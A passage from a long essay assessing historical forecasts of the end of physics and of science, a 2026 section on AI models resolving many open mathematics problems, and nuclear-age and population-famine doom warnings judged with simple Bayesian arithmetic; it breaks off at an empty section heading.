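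Lorentz (1925) wrote of these years in *Max Planck und die Quantentheorie* that a science had rarely changed so deeply in barely a decade.

### How common the belief was

By Kragh's figures, the world had between 1,200 and 1,500 academic physicists at the turn of the century, so two statements by Michelson and a recollection of von Jolly are weak evidence of what most of them thought. Kragh cites the historian Lawrence Badash's study *The Completeness of Nineteenth-Century Science* (*Isis*, 1972) to support the judgement that some physicists did think their science essentially complete, but that this was "hardly the generally held view".

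In the 1890s, many physicists were trying to replace the foundations of their field. The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald told German scientists in 1895 that a science based on energy would displace the one based on matter, and he denied that atoms were real. Others wanted to derive all of mechanics from electromagnetism. In 1904 Paul Langevin wrote that this idea was breaking the old physics to pieces and would lead to a simple and harmonious new order. Kragh writes that its supporters felt, in a sense, that they were approaching the end of fundamental physics.

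So Langevin's circle expected a revolution and a completion together. They were right that the foundations were about to change, but quantum theory and relativity changed them in ways that the electromagnetic programme did not foresee, and the new order was not final. Engels had made a similar mistake about industrial England, recognising an exceptional time and misjudging what would come of it. (Later physicists, Stephen Hawking among them, made forecasts of a final theory of their own.)

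The historian Lorraine Daston (2016), in *When Science Went Modern*, goes further than Kragh. In 1831 the philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote that the physical sciences were "continually growing, but never changing". But by 1900, Daston argues, discoveries were arriving so fast that many scientists felt something like vertigo and wondered whether any result would last. As early as 1892 the mathematician Henri Poincaré wanted more precise methods to test whether Newton's law of gravitation could account for everything astronomers saw.

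Daston's most vivid witness is Henry Adams, who called radium a "metaphysical bomb" but was a historian, not a scientist. Kragh is also more moderate, and thinks only a minority of physicists in the 1890s saw a serious crisis. But on either account, it is unlikely that physicists generally thought their work was done.

Much of the complacent picture comes from later physicists. Gooday and Mitchell (2013), in *Rethinking 'Classical Physics'*, argue that nineteenth-century physics was never the unified body of theory that the phrase "classical physics" suggests. The historian Richard Staley holds that Planck created the categories of classical and modern physics together at the 1911 meeting in Brussels, while Gooday and Mitchell think the two labels emerged separately, in a process that lasted into the 1930s. On either view, theorists already knew about the newer physics when they distinguished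 it from the classical kind.

Passon suggests that the false version of Kelvin's lecture has lasted because the revolution looks more dramatic if everyone beforehand thought physics was complete. The false version dates back at least to the mid-1920s, when Louis de Broglie, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, described the second cloud as black-body radiation in his thesis.

Of von Jolly, Michelson and Kelvin, Michelson is the strongest example of an eminent physicist who wrongly claimed that physics was nearly complete. He hedged the claim in 1894 but hardly at all in 1903. Von Jolly should carry less weight because the evidence for his claim is a memory recorded much later, and Kelvin should not be counted.

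### What kind of mistake it was

The laws Michelson trusted mostly survived, though as approximations. At the Earth's orbital speed, relativity changes Newton's predictions for lengths and times by about one part in 200 million. Planck's formula likewise approaches Rayleigh's when hν is small compared with kT. Engineers still design bridges with Newton's mechanics, and nobody has had to withdraw the measurements that supported it.

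The error was to infer from this success that nothing fundamental lay outside the known laws. Physicists had tested Newton's mechanics mainly on objects much larger than electrons and much slower than light. In those conditions, exact and approximate laws would have given the same results to the precision available. The Bayes factor between the two possibilities was therefore close to 1, and thousands more such tests would not have helped to distinguish them.

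The known exceptions were better evidence, and in 1903 Michelson considered how earlier exceptions had turned out. Irregularities in the motion of Uranus had led astronomers to Neptune without having to change Newton's law. A small anomaly in the weight of nitrogen had led Rayleigh to a new element, argon. Both were good precedents for Michelson's rule that exceptions lead to additions.

But his list left out Mercury. Astronomers had known since the late 1850s that Newton's law did not quite account for its motion, and explaining the discrepancy took a new theory of gravity, which Einstein completed in 1915. A discrepancy in a planet's orbit could therefore lead to either a new object or a new law. The size of an anomaly didn't indicate what it would lead to either, since the ether effect that experiments failed to find was one part in 200 million, while the predicted specific heats were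 wrong by more than a quarter.

The physicist who blogs as 4gravitons defends Michelson in *In Defense of Lord Kelvin, Michelson, and the Physics of Decimals*, while conceding that the 1894 remark looks silly in hindsight because it left out relativity and quantum mechanics. But most physicists since then have spent their time working out what known principles imply. Quantum field theory, the present framework for particles and forces, agrees with experiment to ten decimal places in some cases, yet physicists still cannot calculate exactly how quarks are distributed inside a proton. Materials, chemistry and biology are harder still. Offered the answer to one mystery, 4gravitons would choose the full consequences of the known theory over a new theory of quantum gravity.

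This is a fair defence of Michelson's forecast of what physicists would mostly do, but a weaker defence of his forecast about principles. Nearly all the later work 4gravitons has in mind works out quantum theory, which was not among the principles Michelson thought firmly established in 1894. He was also right that precise measurement would lead to discoveries, as the Berlin experiments on black-body radiation had already shown by the time he wrote his book. A young physicist who took his advice to look for discoveries in the decimal places would have done well, if she was prepared to find results that the known laws could not explain.

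## Forecasts of a final theory and of the end of science, from 1928

In 1928, Max Born reportedly told visitors to Göttingen that physics had six months left. Born was a founder of quantum mechanics, the theory that grew out of Planck's units of energy. The remark circulates without a source or date, as in Quotewise's *Physics as we know it will be over in six months*. Stephen Hawking, its best-known teller, included it in his 1980 lecture and again in *A Brief History of Time*, but he was born in 1942 and did not say where he had heard it. His account is therefore weaker evidence than Planck's memory of von Jolly, because Planck was recalling what von Jolly had told him.

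According to Hawking, the forecast rested on Paul Dirac's recent discovery of the equation that governs the electron. The proton was the only other particle of matter then known, and if a similar equation governed it, theorists would have little left to do. But in 1933 Otto Stern's group measured the proton's magnetism and found it two to three times as strong as Dirac's equation implies. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron the year before, and the forces that hold nuclei together turned out to need a separate theory.

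### Why Dirac's claim has lasted

In his 1929 paper *Quantum Mechanics of Many-Electron Systems*, Dirac himself wrote that physicists completely knew the laws behind "a large part of physics and the whole of chemistry". The only difficulty was that the equations were much too complicated to solve.

Quantum mechanics describes a molecule's electrons with a single function that depends on all their positions at once. Each electron has three coordinates, so recording the function for N electrons at just ten values of each coordinate takes 10^(3N) numbers. That is 1,000 for the one electron in a hydrogen atom and 10^30 for the ten electrons in a water molecule. Dirac therefore asked for approximate methods, and chemists have been improving them ever since.

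Dirac's claim has held up mainly because he limited it. Chemical reactions involve energies of a few electronvolts per atom, while changes inside a nucleus typically involve millions. A chemist needs to know a nucleus's charge and mass, and occasionally its magnetism, but not what it is made of, so the discovery of neutrons and quarks did not change the laws of chemistry. Like Michelson, Dirac was extrapolating, since in 1929 physicists had tested quantum mechanics on only a few simple atoms and molecules. But he extrapolated to larger collections of the same particles at similar energies, whereas Michelson had vouched for laws in conditions that nobody had examined.

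Dirac's one mistake was to think that relativity was of no importance in chemistry. The innermost electrons of a gold atom move at more than half the speed of light, and the resulting changes in the atom give gold its colour. His 1928 equation for the electron already included this effect, so he had misjudged the importance of a law he already knew.

### Hawking's candidate

On 29 April 1980 Hawking gave his inaugural lecture as holder of Dirac's old chair at Cambridge, titled "Is the End in Sight for Theoretical Physics?" In a later talk, *The Theory of Everything*, he recalled asking what the chances were of finding a complete unified theory by the end of the century. He meant a single consistent theory of all the forces that would account for every possible observation. It would need laws governing change across space and time, and a rule for how the universe began. At the White House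 in 1998 he said he had given even odds of success within twenty years.

His candidate was N = 8 supergravity. Every particle has a spin, which comes in multiples of ½. Electrons and quarks have spin ½. The photon, which carries the electromagnetic force, has spin 1, and the graviton, the supposed carrier of gravity, has spin 2. Supersymmetry is a proposed symmetry that pairs each particle with another whose spin differs by ½.

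N = 8 means that the theory has eight supersymmetries. Start with a graviton whose spin points along its direction of motion, which counts as +2. Each supersymmetry can lower this number by a half, and each can act only once. The number of ways to take k steps is the number of ways to choose k things from eight:

1, 8, 28, 56, 70, 56, 28, 8, 1

Eight steps lead from +2 to −2, the value for a graviton spinning the other way. The theory therefore contains one graviton, 8 particles of spin 3/2, 28 of spin 1, 56 of spin 1/2 and 70 of spin 0. A ninth supersymmetry would require a spin above 2, and theorists know of no workable theory of such particles interacting with gravity. So eight is the maximum, and theorists cannot add particles at will. This restriction was much of the theory's appeal, because a final theory should involve no arbitrary choices.

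The theory's particles did not match the known ones. Hawking admitted in the lecture that the 28 particles of spin 1 could not include all the carriers of the known forces. He suggested that many apparently elementary particles were really made up of the theory's particles. Nobody has found such compounds, and by the mid-1980s most theorists seeking a unified theory had moved on to string theory, which replaces point-like particles with tiny vibrating strings. In the 1990s supergravity returned as an approximation to a larger theory, which string theorists have not finished.

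White (2002) observed in the biography *Stephen Hawking* that ten years after the lecture the end looked no closer, though Hawking was still optimistically proclaiming it. By the late 1990s Hawking conceded that physicists would not quite make it by the end of the century. In his 1998 lecture he nevertheless offered even odds that they would succeed within the next twenty years, and he lost that bet too. A well-calibrated forecaster would lose two independent bets at even odds one time in four, so the two losses alone are not very damning. It looks worse that he kept the same twenty-year horizon after the first candidate theory had failed.

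### Gödel's theorem and Hawking's change of mind

Four years later, in the lecture *Godel and the End of Physics*, Hawking (2002) said he no longer thought anyone would find a final theory, a complete set of laws of nature that would in principle predict the future to any accuracy from the state of the universe at one time. He said he was glad that the search would never end.

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent list of axioms can settle every question about whole numbers, provided that the list covers ordinary arithmetic and a mechanical procedure could write it out. He constructed a statement that amounts to "this statement has no proof from these axioms". If the statement had a proof, it would be false, and the axioms would have led to a falsehood. Otherwise, it is true but cannot be derived from the axioms.

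Hawking drew two connections with physics. The first was that a physical theory is a mathematical model, so if some mathematical results can't be proved, some physical outcomes may be impossible to predict. He gave the example of dividing an even number of wooden blocks into two piles, neither of which can form a rectangle. Goldbach's conjecture about prime numbers amounts to the claim that this is always possible. If nobody could prove the conjecture, nobody could deduce from the laws of physics whether the blocks can always be divided this way. The second connection, set out in the blog post *Gödel and the end of physics*, was that a final theory is itself part of the universe it describes, so it seems open to the same problem of self-reference as Gödel's statement.

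The second connection is only an analogy. Physicists and their papers consist of particles, but a law about how particles move need not include any claim about what physicists can prove. The astronomer John Barrow accepted a version of the first connection. He argued in *Gödel and Physics* that there is no reason to expect Gödel's theorem to hinder the search for the laws of nature, but that it will limit what people can predict from them. The Game of Life, a simple computer game, illustrates the difference between knowing laws and predicting their outcomes. Its complete rules fit on a postcard, yet mathematicians have proved that no single method can determine, for every starting pattern, whether the pattern will die out.

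Gödel's theorem is a serious obstacle to a complete theory if such a theory has to answer every question about what will happen. If it only has to state the laws, as Dirac claimed to do for chemistry, Hawking's change of mind has even less support than his earlier optimism, which also had little.

### Weinberg's case without a date

In *Dreams of a Final Theory* (1992), Steven Weinberg defended the same hope but set no deadline. He asked readers to take any fact, such as the whiteness of chalk, and keep asking why. The answers lead from the chemistry of chalk to the behaviour of electrons in atoms, and from there to the few equations of the standard model, the current theory of particles. Starting from a quite different fact leads to much the same equations. Weinberg inferred that explanations converge, and a final theory would be where they meet.

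Weinberg also argued that physicists might recognise such a theory by its rigidity. When he tried to alter quantum mechanics slightly, the changes tended to produce absurdities, which suggested to him that some of it would survive in any later theory. He allowed that the final theory might be centuries away or too hard for human minds, and he did not expect it to end the study of turbulence or consciousness.

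Convergence is evidence that physical explanations have a common source, but it can't show that the source has no deeper explanation. In Maxwell's day many explanations converged on Newton's mechanics. Weinberg also had an interest in persuading readers, since the book made the case for the Superconducting Super Collider, a huge particle accelerator that Congress cancelled in 1993. The cosmologist James Peebles holds a weaker view. In *The Physicists' Philosophy of Physics*, Peebles (2024) lists as a working assumption that research is advancing towards a unified reality, though people may never know it completely. On this view, each theory is a good approximation to the next, as Maxwell's electromagnetism is to its quantum successor.

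Weinberg's forecast is hard to fault, partly because it rules out so few outcomes. Someone deciding what to work on this decade would have learned almost nothing from it.

### Stent and Horgan on the end of discovery

Born and Hawking looked forward to completion as a triumph, but the molecular biologist Gunther Stent thought much of it had already happened and that decline would follow. In *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969), he argued that a science exhausts its subject as it progresses. Biologists had found the structure of DNA in 1953 and worked out the genetic code by 1966, which in his view solved the central puzzle of heredity and left mostly details. Stent made an exception for the brain, which he suspected might be beyond explanation. He also expected prosperity to weaken people's drive to achieve, until society settled into comfortable, uncreative leisure.

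In 1970, a year after the book, Howard Temin and David Baltimore reported an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, the reverse of the usual direction. Over the next decade biologists learned to cut and join genes and to read DNA sequences quickly, and they were surprised to find that many genes come in separated pieces. The double helix and the code are still correct, so Stent was right about the principles he named, but he underestimated how much new instruments would reveal. Antonio Auffinger, a mathematician who has spent years talking to biologists, describes their subject as driven by technology. In *Open problems, open mathematics* (2026), he gives the gene-editing tool CRISPR as an example of a technique that let people reach phenomena they previously could not, and says that whole fields of biology emerge and die within years.

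John Horgan, a science journalist, extended the argument to all of pure science in *The End of Science* (1996). He argued that no later discovery would match evolution, the double helix, relativity, quantum mechanics and the big bang, because these were true and could be discovered only once. He expected scientists to refine and apply them. Those who wanted more would drift into speculation that no experiment could test, as he thought string theorists already had.

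Horgan's forecast has held up better than his critics expected. In 2002 he bet the physicist Michio Kaku $1,000 that by 2020 nobody would have won a Nobel Prize for a unified theory of all the forces, and he won. But in 1998 astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which they still cannot explain. Horgan's forecast is difficult to grade because it is a matter of taste whether that discovery belongs on his list of great ones.

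Even if nothing since 1996 belongs on the list, thirty years without such a discovery would be only weak evidence for Horgan's thesis. If discoveries of that size arrive at random about once every sixty years (an invented rate), even a healthy science would go thirty years without one about 61% of the time. The Bayes factor in Horgan's favour is then 1/0.61, or about 1.6, which would raise a 20% belief in his thesis to about 29%.

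Some of Horgan's opponents are as sure as he is. Richard Panek writes in *The Comforting Certainty of Unanswered Questions*, published in Nautilus, that we can be certain science will never near its end. He opens with the false version of Kelvin's lecture. Even if he had the story right, physicists' past mistakes about whether their field was complete would not prove his claim.

### Mathematics in 2026

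Mathematics now offers a way to test claims that a field is complete while events are still unfolding. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's Claude models. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how far the prime numbers stray from their average spacing. Many theorems had been proved only on the assumption that it was true, and those that needed no other unproved assumption now hold unconditionally.

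*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open mathematical problems as resolved in six months, nearly all of them by AI. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the most in any earlier year was four. At the same pace, the other 68 would be resolved in about thirteen months, although they are presumably harder.

Experts had mostly made the opposite error from Born. In February the mathematician Martin Hairer called mathematics "quite 'safe'" from AI, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that a month before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, Terence Tao expected a proof around 2050.

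A field can remain incomplete after every problem on a list is solved, because the list holds only questions that people have already asked. Its contents also depend on who compiles it. djbinder ranked problems by how often papers mention them, while ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) has language models compare problems in pairs for importance. The website Left to Solve listed 57,410 precisely stated open problems in late November. OpenAI had released 372 results on 6 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that these came from about 4,000 problems that the company had posed to its model, so roughly nine in ten of the problems were left without a published result. Of the 372, the model solved 63% in full and settled special cases of another 27%.

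The history of mathematics supports the same answer. David Hilbert listed 23 problems in 1900, and mathematicians resolved most of them, at least in part, over the next century, as their subject grew enormously. Gödel's theorem also guarantees that no fixed set of axioms will settle all of arithmetic, and physics has no such guarantee. But the theorem does not guarantee that the remaining questions will be interesting.

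Some fields, though, have suffered severe losses. Xiaolei Wu, a mathematician who wrote in to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), went through the group theory section of OpenAI's release and found that it included almost all the major open problems in the field. Henry Wilton added that such problems give mathematicians structure and a way to measure progress. A field that loses them all in one day has to find new ones, and Nicholas Williams pointed out that deciding what the good conjectures should be was always part of the job. Auffinger expects some new problems to come from biology, because many of the questions he hears from biologists need mathematics that does not exist yet.

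People also still have to understand many of the proofs. The day after the release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of them yet. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the difficulty of finding even approximate solutions to certain problems. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture for as long as he had known her, and Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes her as finding the paper impossible to read without AI help. He expects people to do new things with the new ideas once they understand them. The amount left to understand has since grown, because Alpöge's proof arrived as about 17 million lines of computer-checked code.

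Young mathematicians seem less worried about mathematics running out than about having no part in it. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs, almost all before OpenAI's October release. 69.9% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months, and Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 76.3% of respondents expected more difficulty getting an academic post. The survey spread through department mailing lists and word of mouth, so worried people may have been more likely to answer.

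The written answers are more informative than the percentages. One respondent found it harder to justify building theory in small steps when "the test problem at the end is bashed out". Another compared an AI proof to a bridge between two peaks, which a person can cross without touching the rock of the valley below. A third thought that the human role was shifting from solving to explaining. A fourth, who wrote "I just wanted to know", was fairly relaxed because pushing the frontier forward had never been the main point.

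Hawking ended his 1980 lecture by saying that computers still needed human direction but were improving so fast that they might take over theoretical physics altogether. Perhaps, he said, the end was in sight for theoretical physicists, if not for theoretical physics. He gave no odds for this forecast, but applied to mathematics it already looks better than his forecast of a final theory, to which he gave even odds.

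## Warnings that one generation would decide human survival, from 1945

Physicists also made the first peril claims of the nuclear age. In June 1945, seven scientists on the American atomic bomb project sent the Secretary of War a document known as the Franck Report, which urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on Japan. They warned that a nuclear arms race would begin no later than the morning after the United States revealed the weapon, and that other nations might then need three or four years to catch up. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, thought the Soviet Union would need up to twenty. It tested a bomb in August 1949, almost exactly four years after Hiroshima, as the philosopher Bertrand Russell (1961) pointed out in *Has Man a Future?*

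The scientists were forecasting how long competent engineers would take to repeat what they had just done themselves, and they understood that work well. Forecasts of what governments would do with the bombs were much less accurate.

### What the scientists and their allies claimed

In March 1946 the Federation of American Scientists published *One World or None*, in which Niels Bohr, Albert Einstein, Robert Oppenheimer and others explained the atomic bomb to the public. Philip Morrison, who had inspected the ruins of Hiroshima, described what a single bomb would do to Manhattan. Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated that several countries could build one in about five years. The title summed up the warning that nations would either bring the bomb under common control or destroy one another, but it included no date or odds.

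The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by veterans of the Manhattan Project, put the Doomsday Clock on its cover in June 1947, with the hands at seven minutes to midnight. The artist, Martyl Langsdorf, chose seven minutes largely because it looked right. Later settings included two minutes in 1953, after the first hydrogen bomb tests, seventeen minutes in 1991, and 85 seconds in January 2026, by which time the setting also reflected climate change and other dangers. Nobody can check the clock against events, because a minute on it doesn't represent a particular probability or length of time. The clock stayed at seven minutes throughout the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 because the crisis ended before anyone could change the setting.

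In a 1950 essay, *The Future of Mankind*, Russell wrote that one of three things would happen by the end of the century "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs": human life would end, civilisation would collapse into barbarism after a catastrophic loss of population, or a single government would unite the world and hold all the major weapons. More than six million people heard his radio talk on the subject on 23 December 1954, according to McMaster University's *Man's Peril*. In a 1967 essay, reproduced in McMaster University's *The Last Essay*, he called it "practically certain" that the next serious war would exterminate humanity, and said that all competent authorities agreed.

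The novelist and scientist C. P. Snow made the boldest prediction with a deadline, in a speech to American scientists in December 1960. He said that unless governments restricted nuclear arms, "within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off." He called this a certainty, and reasoned that if enough countries made enough bombs, some would explode through accident, folly or madness.

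The argument is sound for a long enough period but does not support the ten years. If bombs have the same chance p of going off in each year, the chance that some go off within n years is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For any p above zero, this probability approaches 1 as the years pass, but it reaches 99% within ten years only if p is at least about 37% a year. If p is 1% a year, the probability is just under 10% after ten years and reaches 50% after 69 years. Snow's statistical argument alone could not show which figure for p was closer to the truth.

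Some of the scientists said openly that they wanted to frighten people. The Bulletin's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, said that one purpose of the magazine was "to preserve civilization by scaring men into rationality" (quoted by the political scientist John Mueller in *Overstating the Effects*, 2009). Another scientist thought "the preaching of doom" was the only dependable tactic. They may well have believed their warnings, but warnings meant to frighten people are weak evidence of how large the danger is. The historian Paul Boyer, whom Mueller cites, thinks the tactic backfired because frightened Americans came to rely more heavily on the bomb for protection.

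### The earlier alarm about gas

Before the Second World War, many people, including the British prime minister Stanley Baldwin, had also warned that the coming war would wipe out European civilisation. A former War Ministry official told the House of Lords that 40 tons of gas could kill the whole population of London. In a lecture on the Tanner Lectures website (2024), the physicist Freeman Dyson recalled that his generation had expected to die in the war, but that "most of us did, unexpectedly, survive."

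Figures from the First World War should have made people doubt the claim about London. Mueller reports that armies used well over a ton of gas for each death it caused. At that rate, 40 tons would have killed fewer than 40 people. The same amount would have killed more people in a crowded city without masks, but to kill London's roughly eight million inhabitants, each ton would have had to be more than 200,000 times as deadly as it was in the trenches.

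The nuclear warnings rested on much better evidence. A single bomb had killed roughly 100,000 people at Hiroshima, and the largest hydrogen bombs of the 1950s were about a thousand times more powerful. Winston Churchill had written between the wars that mankind now held the tools of its own extermination. He was wrong about gas, but by 1960 it was at least plausible that nuclear weapons could destroy civilisation, if not kill every human being. The main uncertainty was whether anyone would use them.

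### What happened

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since the bombing of Nagasaki, and no weapon has produced a nuclear explosion by accident. Snow's forecast came closest to being right when American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968. The conventional explosives in some of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium.

Mueller collects several of the failed forecasts in the Cato Institute's *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter*. The table lists some of them alongside the Franck Report.

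| Forecast | Made | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Franck Report: other nations may catch up in three or four years | 1945 | Soviet test in 1949 |
| Russell: extinction, barbarism or world government by 2000 | 1950 | None of them |
| John F. Kennedy: perhaps 10, 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1964 election | 1960 | Five |
| Snow: bombs go off within ten years unless governments restrict them | 1960 | None went off, after partial restrictions |
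| Russell: the next serious war will almost certainly exterminate humanity | 1967 | No war of the kind he meant |
| Hans Morgenthau, a scholar of international relations: the world is moving "ineluctably" towards strategic nuclear war | 1979 | No such war, but he set no date |

Russell's three possibilities did not include the actual outcome, in which rival governments kept their bombs but did not use them. That outcome was foreseeable, since Churchill predicted in 1955 that safety might be "the sturdy child of terror". UnHerd (2021) suggests other reasons Russell's forecast failed, including that most countries found nuclear arsenals not worth the trouble, that people tend to muddle through and, most disturbingly, that Russell was almost right.

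In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated that American missiles were approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles than the five on his screen. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine carrying a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts its captain wanted to fire, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. President Kennedy later put the chance of war during the crisis at between one in three and even, according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen.

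It is hard to say how close these incidents came to nuclear war. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the report. The historian Gerard DeGroot, in *Dismissing Doomsday*, recalls asking his students when the world came nearest to nuclear war. Most named Cuba, the Yom Kippur War or the conflict between India and Pakistan, but one shouted "NEVER!", arguing that no nation would be stupid enough to use the weapons. The student had a point about deliberate attacks, but a government misled by a false alarm could launch missiles in what it believed was self-defence.

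Some restraint followed the Cuban missile crisis. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Boyer, in *From Activism to Apathy*, quotes one conservative journalist on the "euphoria" that greeted it. The treaty still allowed underground tests, and both superpowers conducted more tests after it than before. The non-proliferation treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, went further. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections, while those that had them promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, fewer than the lowest number Kennedy predicted for 1964.

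In 1967 the British physicist John Cockcroft said the world was a "slip of the switch" from nuclear devastation, particularly by smaller countries with poor control systems (NZ Press Association, *Nuclear War Warning*). The former diplomat George Kennan compared the nuclear powers to lemmings heading for the sea (quoted in Humphry 1982).

### Why such warnings are hard to score

Nobody can say whether Kennedy was right about the odds of war in 1962. If he put them at one in three and a calmer adviser put them at one in a hundred, peace was 67% likely by Kennedy's estimate and 99% likely by the adviser's. The peaceful outcome therefore favours the adviser's estimate by a Bayes factor of only about 1.5.

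The 81 years since Nagasaki are more informative. If the risk of nuclear war had been the same every year, the chance of getting through the whole period without one would be:

| Risk each year | Chance of 81 years without nuclear war |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 0.1% | 92% |

The absence of nuclear war so far is therefore 28 times as likely if the yearly risk was 1% as if it was 5%, but only about twice as likely at 0.1% as at 1%. Mueller writes, "Either we are the luckiest people in history or the risks have been overstated." But at 1% a year, people had slightly less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war until now, and the same risk would bring one within a century about 63% of the time. The record is strong evidence against Snow's near certainty, which implied a yearly risk of more than a third, but it gives little reason to reject the view that the risk was 1% a year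 and that this was intolerable.

Luke Muehlhauser, who was reading nuclear history for lessons about governing AI, largely sided with Mueller on the importance of nuclear weapons. He concluded in *Notes on 'Atomic Obsession' (2009)*, posted as lukeprog (2019), that they had turned out to matter less than most people in the 1940s expected. That may be right about their effect on international politics so far, but it doesn't settle how likely a war was.

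Warnings may also have lowered the risk. The Nation's *How a News Report on Hiroshima Helped Prevent Nuclear War* credits John Hersey's 1946 account of six survivors, which used the lives of people such as clerks and doctors to make the bomb's effects easier to grasp than physics did. The claim is plausible but almost impossible to test. Other influences are easier to trace. Russell's 1954 broadcast led to a joint manifesto with Einstein and then to the Pugwash conferences, where Soviet and Western scientists discussed arms control before their governments could agree on it. Mueller attributes the slow spread of nuclear weapons mainly to their cost and the hostility they provoke. He may be right about most countries, but in the 1970s and 1980s American pressure, motivated by worry about proliferation, helped to end secret weapons programmes in South Korea and Taiwan.

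Still, a forecaster should not get credit for every disaster that fails to happen. One reasonable test is whether people took the steps the forecaster called for and those steps could explain the outcome. A warning about the ozone layer passes this test. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out, the amount in the air later fell, and the ozone layer began to recover. Russell's forecast fails the test, because he called for a world government and nobody created one. Snow's is harder to judge. Governments moved their tests underground and negotiated a treaty, but the world's stock of nuclear weapons grew from about 20,000 to nearly 40,000 during his ten years.

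Another problem with warnings of extinction is that only survivors can look back on them. Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth, each entering what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils, a limited period of unusually high extinction risk. The risk over the whole period is 10% on half of the planets and 90% on the other half. On every planet, somebody warns that people now alive will decide whether their species survives.

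| | Low-risk planets | High-risk planets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Extinct by the end | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Surviving | 450 | 50 | 500 |

If the inhabitants of 500 out of 1,000 planets died out, historians on each surviving planet would still find that no forecast of extinction there had ever come true. They would find the same if every planet had faced a 1% risk, or a 99% risk, so the failure of past forecasts gives no indication of the danger. This holds whether the archives contain three failed forecasts or three hundred.

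Survival is still evidence of low risk, with a Bayes factor of 9. Of the 500 surviving planets, 450 were low-risk, so a survivor who started at even odds should now be 90% confident that their planet is low-risk.

Some philosophers would object that survivors were bound to find that they had survived. In a 2010 paper, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that an "anthropic shadow" hides the catastrophes that would have prevented anyone from observing them, and leads people to underestimate such risks. Teruji Thomas replied in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that there is no such bias. An example from the philosopher John Leslie supports Thomas. If fifty marksmen all miss a prisoner, he could not have lived to observe any other outcome, but he still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose.

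The survivorship problem does not arise for most nuclear wars, because they would leave many witnesses. Even a war that killed half of humanity today would leave more than four billion people alive. So the problem does not excuse Snow's forecast, which was only that some bombs would go off, and it applies to only one of Russell's three possibilities.

### Ehrlich's famines

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich gave a warning that was easy to check. He began by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over. Hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", and nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. He wrote that he had yet to meet anyone familiar with the situation who thought India would be self-sufficient in food by 1971, if ever.

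Famines in the 1970s killed a few million people in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere. The world's death rate fell by about a quarter over the next twenty years, while the population grew from 3.5 billion to more than 5 billion. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970, and by the end of the decade the country no longer depended on regular grain imports.

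New crop varieties were responsible for much of this. Traditional wheat is tall and tends to fall over when fertiliser makes its heads of grain heavy. Norman Borlaug, an American plant breeder working in Mexico, used a Japanese dwarf variety to breed wheat with short, stiff stalks that could carry the extra weight. His plants also resisted rust, a fungus that ruins harvests. Breeders in the Philippines released a similar short-stalked rice in 1966.

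The seeds needed fertiliser, reliable water and farmers willing to try them, so policy mattered as well. India imported 18,000 tonnes of Mexican seed wheat in 1966, guaranteed farmers a price for their grain and increased the fertiliser supply. American food aid helped feed the country during the droughts of 1965 to 1967. India's wheat harvest in the spring of 1968 was a record, so evidence against the forecast was appearing as the book went on sale.

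In 2009 Ehrlich and his wife Anne, who had co-written the book without credit, defended it. They said its scenarios were stories to help readers think, not predictions, and that hunger and related diseases had killed hundreds of millions of people since 1968. They also said the new crops had gained time but caused serious environmental damage. When Borlaug accepted the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970, he had also said that the new crops had won only a breathing space and that population growth still had to slow.

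The defence is fair for the scenarios, but the forecast of mass starvation is in the book's opening lines, outside any scenario. Chronic hunger was not new in the 1970s. Ehrlich had predicted a sharp change for the worse, and his forecast about the death rate was wrong.

Defenders also say that the book helped to bring birth rates down. Birth rates did fall a great deal, but fewer births in the 1970s could do little for the people already alive, whom Ehrlich expected to starve. He had also said that no crash programme could prevent the famines, so if one did, he was wrong. Some of his advice would have made the famines more likely. He endorsed a proposal to end food aid to countries that its proponents thought beyond saving, including India.

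Ehrlich's mistake resembles that of Malthus and Ricardo, who expected limited land to halt growth. Ehrlich had good evidence of how fast the population was growing, but he badly underestimated how much more food an acre could produce.

### A count of alleged false alarms

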